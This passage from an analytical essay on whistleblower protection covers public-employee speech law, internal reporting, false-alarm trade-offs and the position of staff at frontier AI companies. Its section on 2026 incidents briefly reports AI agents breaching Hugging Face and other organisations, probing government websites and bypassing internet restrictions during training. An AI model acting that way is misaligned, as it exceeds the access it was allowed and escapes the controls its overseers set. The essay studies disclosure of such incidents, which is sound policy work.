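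### How public employers must weigh disruption

American constitutional law already has a way to weigh disruption against the value of speech, but only for government employees. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), as Purdy describes it, the Supreme Court held that a teacher had a constitutional right to criticise his school board over its funding of athletics. Under the *Pickering* test, courts weigh the employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on a matter of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently.

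Suppose the sealant engineer worked for a public laboratory and told the health agency about the fumes. The danger is plainly a matter of public concern, so the court would ask how her report affected the laboratory. A confidential letter that led to one inspection would weigh little against her, but a week of television interviews in which she insulted a supervisor she works with every day would weigh more, even if she told the truth throughout. The law might therefore protect her warning in one form and not in another, which gives her a reason to choose the quieter one.

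The Court narrowed this protection in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). A prosecutor had written to his superiors that he doubted a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant, and he claimed that they punished him for it. The Court held that public employees do not speak as citizens when they speak as part of their official duties, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline. In such cases, courts do not weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interests.

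If the engineer's job includes reporting test results to her supervisor, the Constitution does not protect her when she does so, but it may protect her if she writes to a newspaper instead. The rule is hardest on people employed to find dangers, who are also the people most likely to know about them. Statutes can protect their internal reports, but the constitutional rule by itself gives them a reason to skip their managers, which is an odd result for anyone who wants workers to raise problems internally first.

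None of these constitutional rules binds private employers, because the First Amendment restricts the government. A legislature could write a similar balancing test into a statute for private companies. The test would consider actual disruption, so an employer could not win merely by calling the worker disloyal, but the engineer would have to guess the result before speaking. A statute that simply protected confidential reports to a named agency about serious danger would be cruder, but she could read it and know whether she was protected.

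### Reporting inside first

The usual compromise is to require employees to report inside the company first. Purdy says experts generally agree on this principle. It fits a view of loyalty that the Stanford entry takes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who saw loyalty as a reason to stay with a declining institution and speak up while it might still be put right. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) says that going to the public, usually through the media, raises more ethical questions than reporting to managers or a supervisory authority.

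Internal reporting can protect both the company and the public. Oswald argues that a company can often act faster than law enforcement, choose the best remedy and decide when to announce the news, which spares innocent staff and investors. The sealant maker might be able to change its formula at a cost of 3, while an official warning would cost it 10.

Whether she should tell the company first then depends on how likely it is to fix the sealant. If she goes straight to the agency, the net gain is 15, leaving aside what happens to her. If she tells the company and it fixes the sealant, the gain is 22. If the company refuses and she then goes to the agency, the delay causes harm worth 5 and the gain is only 10. Telling the company first is better on average if the chance of a fix is above about 42 percent. If there is also an even chance that, after refusing, her managers frighten her into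 silence, that threshold rises to about 59 percent.

Only some companies would pass that test. Oswald thinks employees have no duty to report internally if their company has no effective way of dealing with reports. He cites the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which settled a whistleblower case for $3 billion after its managers ignored misconduct that their own investigation had uncovered. A well-meant channel can also deteriorate. In the 1920s the chairman of IBM, Thomas Watson Sr., began hearing employees' grievances in person. By 2009, when the company had hundreds of thousands of employees, those who answered a survey believed that the people deciding such complaints sided with management, and that complaining was bad for a career.

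An internal report is useless if its recipients already know about the danger and have decided to accept it. Macey remarks that it is "hardly whistleblowing" to report misconduct to the people engaged in it. The same applies to a lawful hazard. If the AI tester's leaders have read the results and released the model, telling them again only identifies the employee who objects. Purdy, drawing on Larmer, lists two other exceptions: when someone is in immediate danger, and when a warning would give the employer time to remove or cover up evidence.

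An internal-first rule also makes it harder to report confidentially. The sealant engineer was willing to write to the agency when the company had only a one-in-five chance of tracing the letter to her. If she has already complained to her manager, the company might guess correctly nine times in ten. Her expected loss would then rise to 1.8, far more than speaking is worth to her, and she would not write. The rule could therefore stop her from reporting to the agency even though it formally allows her to.

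For these reasons, reporting inside first makes more sense as advice than as a condition of legal protection. A worker who ignores good advice may have behaved badly towards her employer, but under a legal condition, a worker who misjudges her managers, or can't later prove that they would have buried the report, loses her job for a warning that may have been correct. Employers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to require internal reports first when it was writing the rules for its reward programme, and it declined. A legislature that does want such a rule should at least exempt urgent dangers, likely cover-ups and hazards that senior managers already know about, and give the company a short deadline to respond.

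## Whether one worker's judgment of risk can be trusted

The sealant engineer has no evidence of a broken law, only some test results and her opinion that the danger is too great. Defenders of employer discretion can fairly object that a law protecting her would also have to protect a colleague who thinks no solvent is safe. Any worker might then qualify for protection based on a private view of acceptable risk.

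### A doctor and a toxicologist

Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some people suspected of causing cancer. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the whole team at first agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. Everyone except Pierce then decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently because the marketing division told them to.

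Pierce refused, saying the work would violate the Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned because she believed the company was demoting her. The court assumed in her favour that she lost her job only because of the dispute, but still ruled against her.

The judges adopted a public-policy exception for New Jersey, which barred employers from firing someone for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate could come from statutes, regulations, court decisions or some professional codes. But the judges found none against Pierce's research. She had testified that she didn't know whether saccharin was unsafe, only that it was controversial, and her lawyer conceded that she would not ask a jury to decide whether it was. Ortho also had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration before it could test the drug on people, so her work could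 not yet have harmed anyone. The court wrote that "chaos would result" if a single doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued.

Justice Pashman dissented and wanted a trial. He cited four codes on medical experiments, including the Nuremberg Code and two versions of the Declaration of Helsinki. These codes answer the objection less well than they seem to. One part of the 1964 Helsinki declaration tells researchers to stop if "in his or their judgment" the work may harm the subject, so a doctor who relies on it is still relying on her own judgment of the risk.

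United States Steel fired a salesman after he called a new product dangerous. In *Geary v. United States Steel* (1974), which the New Jersey Supreme Court cited, a Pennsylvania court rejected his claim, partly because he was not qualified to make technical judgments.

New Jersey later passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act, which protects employees who object to a practice they reasonably believe is incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or welfare. The best test of its reach is the New Jersey Supreme Court's decision in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998). Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist, ran Mobil's environmental health laboratory. In September 1989 he lectured managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary on the hazards of gasoline. His slide put the benzene in regular gasoline sold in Japan at 2.5 to 3.5 percent. By his account, one of the managers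 told him that the subsidiary's own gasoline contained 5.7 or 5.8 percent.

Benzene can cause leukaemia, and Mehlman told the managers to reduce the amount in the gasoline or stop selling it. One manager replied that changing a single refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. The morning after Mehlman returned home, Mobil barred him from his laboratory, and in November it fired him, saying he had used company resources for his wife's publishing business. A jury disbelieved Mobil and awarded him nearly $7 million. The trial judge overturned most of the verdict, but two higher courts ruled for Mehlman.

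No Japanese law at the time expressly prohibited gasoline with that much benzene, so Mehlman was objecting to a lawful hazard. He won because he could point to limits that others had set. Japan's petroleum association, to which the subsidiary belonged, had adopted a guideline of less than 5 percent about two years earlier. American rules required products with 5 percent benzene or more to carry the word "poison" and a skull and crossbones. The court considered this evidence together and treated the Japanese guideline as practically equivalent to a government regulation. Two justices were not satisfied that a clear mandate had existed in 1989 and would have ordered a new trial.

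The main difference between Mehlman's successful case and Pierce's unsuccessful one is that Mehlman said benzene was dangerous and named a limit that his employer exceeded, while Pierce said only that saccharin was debatable. The FDA would also review Ortho's formula before any patient took it, whereas the Japanese subsidiary of Mehlman's employer did not even have to tell officials how much benzene its gasoline contained. Mehlman also had a statute on his side, but the court said it grew out of *Pierce* and used the earlier case law to decide what counts as a mandate. Expertise and tact don't explain the different outcomes, since both men were senior specialists and Mehlman's demand was at least as blunt as Pierce's refusal.

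Under this rule, the sealant engineer would have a good case if a trade association had already set a limit on the fumes, but she would probably lose if she were the first to notice the danger, even with equally good evidence. New Jersey therefore protects some warnings about lawful hazards, but mostly when someone has already recognised the hazard.

The worry about chaos also applies more to Pierce's refusal than to a report. Ortho's application to the FDA had to include manufacturing details, animal studies and plans for human trials, but the court described no requirement that it mention the team's first verdict or the alternative formula. Pierce could have kept working and written to the FDA about both, and the FDA would still have made the decision.

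### Four ways to be wrong

Mehlman may have had his facts wrong. At trial, the manager who supposedly corrected the slide denied having done so, and testified that gasoline from the three refineries supplying the company had contained 2.1, 2.9 and 4.5 percent benzene that summer. On cross-examination he accepted that the average at the end of the year was 4.9 percent. The jury only had to find that Mehlman's belief was reasonable, so it did not have to settle the exact figure.

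Workers can also have the right facts but only a partial view of the firm. The engineer might not know that the obvious substitute for her sealant catches fire easily, or that another department has already ordered a safer formula. A third kind of error is an unusual tolerance for risk. Two chemists could agree that a product will injure one customer in 100,000 but disagree about whether that is tolerable. Finally, a worker may report in bad faith. Moberly lists motives for inventing misconduct, such as gaining job security, getting ahead of a colleague or taking revenge for a slight, but adds that malicious reports are rare.

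An illegality requirement does little to guard against factual mistakes or bad faith. An accountant can misread a ledger, and a worker who expects to lose his job can invent a fraud as easily as a hazard. The requirement helps somewhat when a worker lacks commercial context, because that context rarely changes whether a payment was a bribe. Its main effect is to screen out warnings that reflect a worker's unusual risk tolerance, since a legislature has already decided how much danger is too much. But it also screens out every correct warning about a lawful hazard.

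Courts and agencies already deal with mistaken and malicious reports under existing whistleblower laws. Anyone who wants to drop the illegality requirement therefore mainly needs another way to deal with people who are unusually afraid of ordinary risks.

The more employees a company has, the more likely it is that at least one will mistake a safe product for a dangerous one. Suppose that 30 employees see the same test results for a safe product, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of thinking it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them does is about 79 percent. An agency that hears from one alarmed employee should therefore ask what the others think. Their silence doesn't prove that they disagree, because they may be afraid to speak. Even open disagreement can mislead. Pierce ended up alone in her view of the formula, but her colleagues had shared it until the marketing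 division intervened.

The engineer can reduce the problem by reporting her measurements along with her conclusions. If she tells the health agency how much of the fumes people breathe in a closed room, and what that dose did to laboratory animals, her temperament hardly matters, because the agency can apply its own standard of acceptable risk.

### When most concerns are mistaken

Even careful workers will produce mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare enough. For illustration, suppose workers have 1,000 concerns they might report, and they report 60 percent of those that are real hazards and 10 percent of those that are not. Each report of a real hazard saves 20 units, and each inquiry costs 1.

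| | 5 percent of concerns are real | 1 percent of concerns are real |
|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 30 | 6 |
| Unreal reports | 95 | 99 |
| Share of reports that are real | 24% | 5.7% |
| Average value of a report | 4.8 | 1.14 |
| Average gain after the cost of inquiry | 3.8 | 0.14 |
| Average gain if each report also causes disruption of 1 | 2.8 | −0.86 |

Workers are equally perceptive in both columns, which differ only in the number of real hazards. In the second column, inquiry produces almost no net benefit, and any appreciable disruption turns it into a net loss. With disruption included, inquiry breaks even when about 1.8 percent of concerns are real. Nobody knows the true rate for lawful hazards, so the table cannot settle the argument for either side.

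The size of the danger matters as much as how often concerns prove real. Even if only 1 percent are real, investigating them is worthwhile if each real report prevents a large enough loss. A high rate of false alarms is therefore a better reason to ignore complaints about minor hazards than to ignore warnings of mass casualties.

The average value of a report can also mislead a legislature, which should judge a new law by the additional reports it produces. Suppose that employees have 1,000 concerns, of which 5 percent are real, and that legal protection raises reporting from 60 to 90 percent of the real concerns and from 10 to 30 percent of the unfounded ones. The law adds 15 real reports and 190 unfounded ones. If each real report saves 20 and each investigation costs 1, the additional reports save 300 and cost 205, for a gain of 95. If each report also causes disruption that costs 1, the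 total cost is 410 and the law does more harm than good, even though the average report would still be worth checking.

### An experiment on false reports

Protection might well increase false reports that much. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested the effect in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg with 648 participants, almost all students. They played 30 rounds in changing groups of four. An employer could break a fictitious rule for profit, which harmed a third party. An employee, who knew whether this had happened, could report it to a prosecutor, who saw only the report and decided whether to investigate. In one version of the game, the employer could then dismiss the employee whether or not the employee had filed a report. In another, anyone who filed a report kept the job.

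Half the employees were less productive than the workers who could replace them, so their employers had good reason to dismiss them. The table gives the main results for the two versions.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
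| More productive employees who reported when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Whistleblower protection led more employees to report real misconduct, but it also led to many false reports from people trying to keep their jobs. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and employers did not behave significantly better. When the researchers removed employers' reason to replace weak staff, protection mildly deterred misconduct, but the share of reports that led to an investigation still fell from 94 to 65 percent.

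The prosecutors' caution looks sensible at first. They gained 10 points for investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 for investigating an innocent one, so an investigation raised their expected score only if the report was more than two-thirds likely to be true. With protection, only 58 percent of reports were true.

Two further versions make that explanation less convincing. In the first, employees got protection only if the prosecutor investigated their report. In the second, the investigation also had to confirm misconduct. This condition cut false reports by less productive employees from 72 to 19 percent and raised the share of true reports from 54 to 76 percent. Yet prosecutors investigated 79 percent of reports in both versions, apparently because they did not notice or did not trust the improvement. An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider,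 2017), attributed more of the prosecutors' weaker response to false reports. The final paper concludes that false reports cannot fully explain it.

Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where someone who invents an accusation may lose friends and future jobs. But the experiment may also understate the problem, because employers broke the rule in roughly 40 to 60 percent of rounds, making true reports far more common than they would be if only 5 percent of concerns were real. Employees also always knew whether the employer had broken the rule, so every false report was deliberate. The experiment thus measures bad faith and provides no direct evidence about honest mistakes or unusual fears, which are the main worry with lawful hazards.

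In the laboratory, people lied less when protection covered only reports that turned out to be correct, but this would be a poor rule for the sealant engineer. She believes there is a one-in-four chance of lung damage, and she could be right about the odds even if no damage appears. Confirmation can also take years. In *Heinisch v. Germany*, a nurse who had truthfully reported her employer lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

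### Screening the reports

Moberly worries that employees' complaints could overwhelm a company's directors and leave them too little time to oversee the business, a problem he calls "noise." He observes that complaints commonly increase after a company opens a hotline.

He proposes that the Securities and Exchange Commission allow, but not require, boards to delegate the first reading of complaints. An ombudsman or an outside firm would sort them and regularly tell the audit committee how many had arrived and of what kinds. That person or firm would answer only to the committee, so that executives could not use the sorting to hide bad news. The committee might receive only complaints that, if true, would require the company to make a public disclosure under securities law, so it would not have to see trivial ones.

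Delegating the first reading could help a great deal. When only 1 percent of concerns are real and each report costs 2 in inquiry and disruption, investigating all 105 reports loses 90. If a first reading costs 0.2 per report and rejects 80 percent of the unfounded reports and 10 percent of the real ones, about 25 reports remain. Investigating those produces a net gain of about 37, after subtracting the cost of the first reading.

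Moberly's proposed threshold is less suitable for lawful hazards. Securities law deals with what matters to investors, and a grave danger to the public may cost the company very little. If people with damaged lungs could never trace their illness to the sealant, the harm might cost the company too little for the engineer's report to meet the threshold. A company that adopted his system would need a separate test for harm to outsiders.

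### Which filters catch which errors

A reasonable-belief test is the most familiar alternative to an illegality requirement. The New Jersey Supreme Court explained that an employee who objects to a practice must have an objectively reasonable belief that it is illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and that it conflicts with some recognised source of public policy. She need not know the precise source when she objects. The test works well when an employee has the facts wrong. If a technical manager tells a toxicologist that the gasoline contains 5.7 percent benzene, the toxicologist can reasonably believe it even if the manager is mistaken.

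The test is a weaker check on invented or confused claims about complicated products. Mechtenberg and colleagues point out that judges often struggle to assess inside information, so a claim without merit may still look reasonable. The test is weakest on risk tolerance, because sensible people disagree about how much danger is acceptable. A court could avoid part of this difficulty by asking only whether the engineer's facts and her estimate of the harm were reasonable, and leaving someone else to decide whether the company should accept a harm of that size.

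The law could settle that question in advance by protecting only warnings of grave harm. This threshold would exclude complaints about minor hazards, including many from people who worry too much about ordinary risks. New Jersey also excludes complaints about practices that threaten only private harm, or harm only to the employee who complains. But a seriousness threshold gives workers a reason to exaggerate, and someone who imagines a large enough disaster can make a very small probability sound urgent. Requiring a "substantial and specific danger" should help if courts read "specific" to mean that the worker must explain how the harm would happen and what evidence she has.

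Expert standards, such as the Japanese benzene guideline, are the best check on unusual risk tolerance, because someone other than the worker sets the limit. Employers can also use them to see in advance which warnings the law will protect. However, standards usually appear only after people have studied a hazard for some time, and the AI tester may find that none exists. If guidelines help employees win lawsuits, companies also have a reason to keep theirs vague or not to write any.

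Confidential channels make workers' mistakes less disruptive, though they don't improve workers' judgment. In the illustration above, removing most of the disruption makes inquiry worthwhile again even when only 1 percent of concerns are real. The agency can also ask the company for the context that the worker lacked. Moberly makes a similar argument for internal channels. A company that hears a mistaken concern can explain the error to the employee before she goes public. But confidentiality also makes it easier to send a careless report, and an agency cannot ask follow-up questions of an anonymous worker who leaves no contact details.

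Some courts have discouraged workers from checking their concerns internally first. In *House v. Carter-Wallace*, an employee had objected to other executives about tooth polish that might have been contaminated. A New Jersey appeals court held that he had no claim under *Pierce* because he had not told a government agency. The state's supreme court later mentioned the ruling without endorsing it. A worker who followed that rule would have to take an untested worry to officials before anyone at the company could correct it.

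A mistaken warning does more harm when more people hear it, so the filters should depend on who receives the warning. Reasonable belief in a serious and specific danger is probably enough for a confidential report to an agency that can investigate. A worker who goes straight to the press could destroy the market for a safe product before anyone has checked her figures, so a legislature could reasonably ask more of her, such as pointing to an outside standard or showing that she told the agency first and it did not respond.

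## What staff at frontier AI companies know, and what keeps them quiet

The AI tester has read results that no official has seen. The information argument assumes that many other people at frontier AI companies are in a similar position, and that the government could not easily learn what they know another way. Both assumptions are more plausible for some kinds of information than for others.

### Why outsiders know so little

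In *Silicon Sentinels* (2025), Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish argue that whistleblower protections can help governments deal with AI companies that know far more than governments do. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) takes five causes of this knowledge gap from the article: AI capabilities improve quickly, models are fairly cheap to steal, nobody can easily inspect how a model works, government agencies have few qualified technical staff, and Congress and Silicon Valley distrust each other.

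Skinner described the same problems of rapid change and a shortage of experts at financial regulators. The low cost of stealing a model probably widens the gap less directly. It gives a company a legitimate reason to keep outsiders away from its models, but this secrecy also hides hazards from outsiders who have no intention of stealing them.

Staff at frontier AI companies have an advantage over outsiders because they see the test results and the records of what the model did, and they know which tests the company skipped. The difficulty of inspecting models is a weaker reason to rely on staff than it seems, because they face it too. A chemist can analyse a sealant, but the engineers who trained a model may be almost as surprised by its behaviour as anyone else.

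Before today's frontier models existed, the law professor Sonia Katyal also argued, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that some oversight had to come from inside the industry, including from whistleblowers, because legislators were reluctant to act and companies knew much more than the public. She was writing about algorithms that discriminate, not ones that might help someone build a weapon. One of her examples is a complaint that Facebook let employers show job advertisements only to men. Women who never saw an advertisement couldn't know what they had missed, so lawyers struggled to find people who could complain.

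Another of Katyal's examples suggests that outsiders can sometimes find problems themselves. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook offered that option to its customers, so a reporter could find it without a source inside the company. But it took an insider, Christopher Wylie, to reveal how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles, and he risked being sued for breaking his nondisclosure agreements. Outsiders can often discover what a product does by using it, but they have much more trouble discovering what a company does out of public view.

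### What staff can see first

Hardly anyone outside a company can repeat its safety tests on a model until the model is released, when thousands of people can try. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that independent testers bring a scale and a range of backgrounds that no company team can match (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). Outsiders might well find the weakness that worried the company's own tester, but they could include someone who wants to make a pathogen. The company tester's main advantage is therefore time, since they can warn officials before a stranger can use the model.

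Staff have a larger knowledge advantage over outsiders when the company uses a model only internally, because customers cannot report problems with it and outside researchers cannot test it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. A regulator may need that information even to establish its jurisdiction. An employee could therefore help an agency a lot just by telling it that a powerful model exists, even without an opinion on whether the model is dangerous.

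Security lapses are also hard to see from outside. The California Report explains that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are valuable to thieves, but that outsiders often cannot tell whether leading developers use protections such as access controls or insider-threat detection. An engineer may know that far too many colleagues can copy the weights. Such a lapse is better reported confidentially, because a newspaper story would also inform thieves.

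Staff may also know that their company has broken its own published promises. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company releasing a model without following the procedure in its safety policy, which may be clearly risky without breaking any law. The policy is public, but usually only insiders know whether the company followed it.

These promises could spare workers from having to rely on their own sense of acceptable risk. Suppose a company promises three weeks of testing for biological dangers and allows one. An employee can report the missing two weeks without claiming to know how dangerous the model is. But LawAI warns that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. The law should therefore also protect employees who report hazards that don't break a company promise.

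Few employees will see everything on this list. Wilson and colleagues describe how workers at the aircraft maker Boeing saw separate safety hazards but did not know about one another, so none could give a full account of the company's failings. The same could easily happen at an AI company if one employee knows about an alarming test and another knows that the weights are poorly guarded. Together, those facts might worry an agency much more than either would alone.

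### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

Supporters of whistleblower protection sometimes cite high estimates of how much whistleblowers reveal. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites Katyal's article for the figure that whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. The 40 percent figure is more than twice the employees' share in the sample of large corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. These estimates differ widely and cover only fraud, so they are a poor basis for predicting what AI staff would reveal.

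Several incidents at AI companies in 2026 offer a more direct but very small test. The dates for the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The sources for OpenAI's September disclosures are the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

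| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | July 20, when OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | July 16, of the breach itself | Hugging Face |
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
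| Probing of US government websites by OpenAI's agents | Summer | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |
| Incident during an OpenAI training run | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |

Where the table says the company knew "by" a date, that is the latest it could have found out, because it had told the public by then.

In every case, the announcement came from the organisation that suffered the incident or the one whose models caused it. This counts against the strong claim that only a whistleblower will reveal a serious problem. Employees may still have raised the alarm internally and pressed the company to go public, though the dates provide no evidence that they did.

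Hugging Face told the public about the breach four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably behind it, so an OpenAI employee could have warned people sooner only by noticing before the company did. The Anthropic case is harder to judge because it depends on when staff noticed the breaches. If they noticed when the breaches began in April, they knew about three months before the public, but if they noticed only in late July, they had almost nothing to add. The time between a company's discovery and its announcement is what matters, and outsiders can usually measure it only if the company says when it first knew.

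The table also makes disclosure look more reliable than it may be, because it can include only incidents that somebody revealed. All four incidents also reached computers outside the company, so the owners of those computers had some chance of noticing. An alarming test result or an unguarded set of weights has no victim who might report it.

The public sometimes learns about a company's internal decisions through leaked documents. Coventry University's *AI whistleblowers* cites a Reuters investigation based on a leaked internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The Coventry article calls AI whistleblowers "regulators of last resort". That seems about right for internal standards, but rather too strong for breaches that a victim can detect.

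### What the company still chooses to reveal

Frontier AI companies already publish a good deal about their models. A system card describes what a new model can do and how the developer tested it. If the tester's company published the biological results in its system card before release, in enough detail for officials to understand, the tester would have little to add. Companies also publish incident reports and let outside organisations examine their work. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR and the safety research group Redwood published reports on the Hugging Face breach alongside OpenAI's own.

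A defender of employer discretion can reasonably prefer these sources to a worker's private account. A system card can present a result alongside many others and explain how the testers obtained it, and an outside evaluator has no grudge against a supervisor at the company. The California Report adds that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such new technology. If so, staff will miss hazards that outsiders find, and a government that relied mainly on insiders would miss them too.

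Each of these sources still depends on the company. The company decides which tests to run and how much of the results to put in a system card, and a model it never sells may have no system card. The company also has to recognise an incident before it can report one, and even where the law requires a report, the agency relies on the company to file it.

Outside evaluators can check some of a company's claims, but they may see only what it gives them. The California Report says that readers of an external evaluation need to know how long the evaluators had, how deeply they could examine the model, whether the developer paid them and whether it limited what they could publish. Many companies' terms of service forbid researchers from testing released models without an invitation, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from bans and lawsuits.

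Contracted evaluators may also know something the public needs to know and be afraid to say it. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases worked for the organisation at fault, but Wilson and colleagues point out that outside contractors often test and audit AI systems. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that the proposed federal law could leave some of these contractors unprotected. An evaluator that loses one developer's trust may lose much of its business, so hiring outsiders may only move the fear of retaliation to another firm.

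The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the California Report uses, scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. The average score for disclosure was 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on how developers reduced those risks, and 15 percent on their models' effects after release. Developers may disclose more now. The index also relied on reports the developers submitted, so it could not reveal what they had left out.

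Employees would still be useful as monitors at a company that disclosed most of its hazards if the ones it hid were the worst. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 100 hazards. It promptly discloses 90 that would each cause 5 units of harm, and hides 10 that would each cause 50 units and be expensive to fix. The hidden hazards account for 500 of the 950 units of harm. If the company hid 10 hazards at random instead, it would conceal only about a tenth of the harm. The value of an employee's information therefore depends less on how much the company discloses than on why it withholds the rest.

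Governments could rely less on employees for information by requiring tests, inspections and reports. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* suggests that whistleblower protections may become even more important where governments choose light regulation instead. Anyone who defends employer discretion and also opposes mandatory testing has to explain how officials would learn of a danger that a company would rather keep secret.

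### What speaking can cost

Employees have not always been able to speak safely even after leaving the company. In May 2024, as Bullock and Arnold recount, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign broad agreements or lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). The agreements would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

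Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms when he was leaving the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity. He described his refusal and his growing concerns on the online forum LessWrong, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI staff who want to raise concerns. Elsewhere, AIWI cites a LessWrong post claiming that OpenAI's exit terms had already bound more than 500 former employees for life. If that number is even roughly right, Kokotajlo's refusal was very unusual.

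The episode prompted the "Right to Warn" letter that June. Its signatories complained about gaps in whistleblower law and said confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. They called for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. Some also said they feared retaliation.

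Wilson and colleagues report that OpenAI employees filed a complaint based on securities law in July 2024, alleging that the company required staff to give up whistleblower rewards and to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. A consent rule would be particularly effective at keeping people quiet, because employees would have to identify themselves to the company before reporting.

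Equity can discourage employees from giving warnings even without an exit agreement. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The value of that equity, roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, depends on the company's success.

Suppose an AI engineer with $2 million in equity would get satisfaction worth $50,000 from speaking, as the sealant engineer did. A 2.5 percent chance of losing the equity would cancel that out, even without counting her salary. So would a warning that lowered the value of her shares by 2.5 percent. A law against retaliation could help with the first loss but not the second, which she would suffer even if her employer treated her perfectly.

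Wealth can also make employees more willing to speak up. An engineer with large savings and several job offers can survive dismissal more easily than a factory worker, and the unemployment-benefit study found that workers complained more when losing a job cost them less. High pay in the AI industry may therefore discourage employees from speaking up while they wait for their shares to vest, but make it easier once they have sold them.

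Foreign staff who lose their jobs may also have to leave the country. Ganz and Koch say that people without US citizenship make up a large part of the AI workforce, and that many depend on their employer to sponsor their visas. They could have to leave while they are still trying to prove that their dismissal was illegal, and a payment several years later would be poor compensation for moving a family abroad.

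Safety staff have a further difficulty because reporting dangers is part of their normal work. An employer may argue that a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, was only doing her job and so was not a whistleblower. Her routine reports also record who found what, which makes a confidential report to an agency easier to trace.

### A dismissal in January 2026

Sayidali and colleagues, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a planned product and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

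The timing alone does not show that OpenAI retaliated. A company may have a good reason to dismiss someone who recently objected to a product, and a rule that treated every such dismissal as punishment would make critics almost impossible to discipline. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern in which AI companies discourage dissent, but they also say that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

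The uncertainty may still affect her former colleagues. Someone deciding whether to object to the next product launch knows that an executive objected and soon lost her job, but probably cannot check the company's explanation. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissal could unintentionally silence people. A trusted outside body that could examine such cases quickly would therefore help innocent employers as well as mistreated workers.

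Some people stay quiet because they agree with the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recalls that after the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, it soon became clear that most employees preferred to work at a conventional startup. They may have thought this was the best way to build AI, or they may have been thinking of their shares in a company then valued at $90 billion. A ban on dismissal would not have turned them into critics in either case, although it might have helped the minority who disagreed.

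Some AI staff do speak up. AIWI's *AI and tech whistleblowers stories* includes 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI took concerns to regulators or the public. Nobody can calculate a reporting rate from the collection, because it leaves out everyone who saw a problem and said nothing.

### Whether staff know and trust the channels

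Good survey figures on this question are scarce. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they might raise, what discourages them from doing so and which channels they know about. The survey was still open in June 2026.

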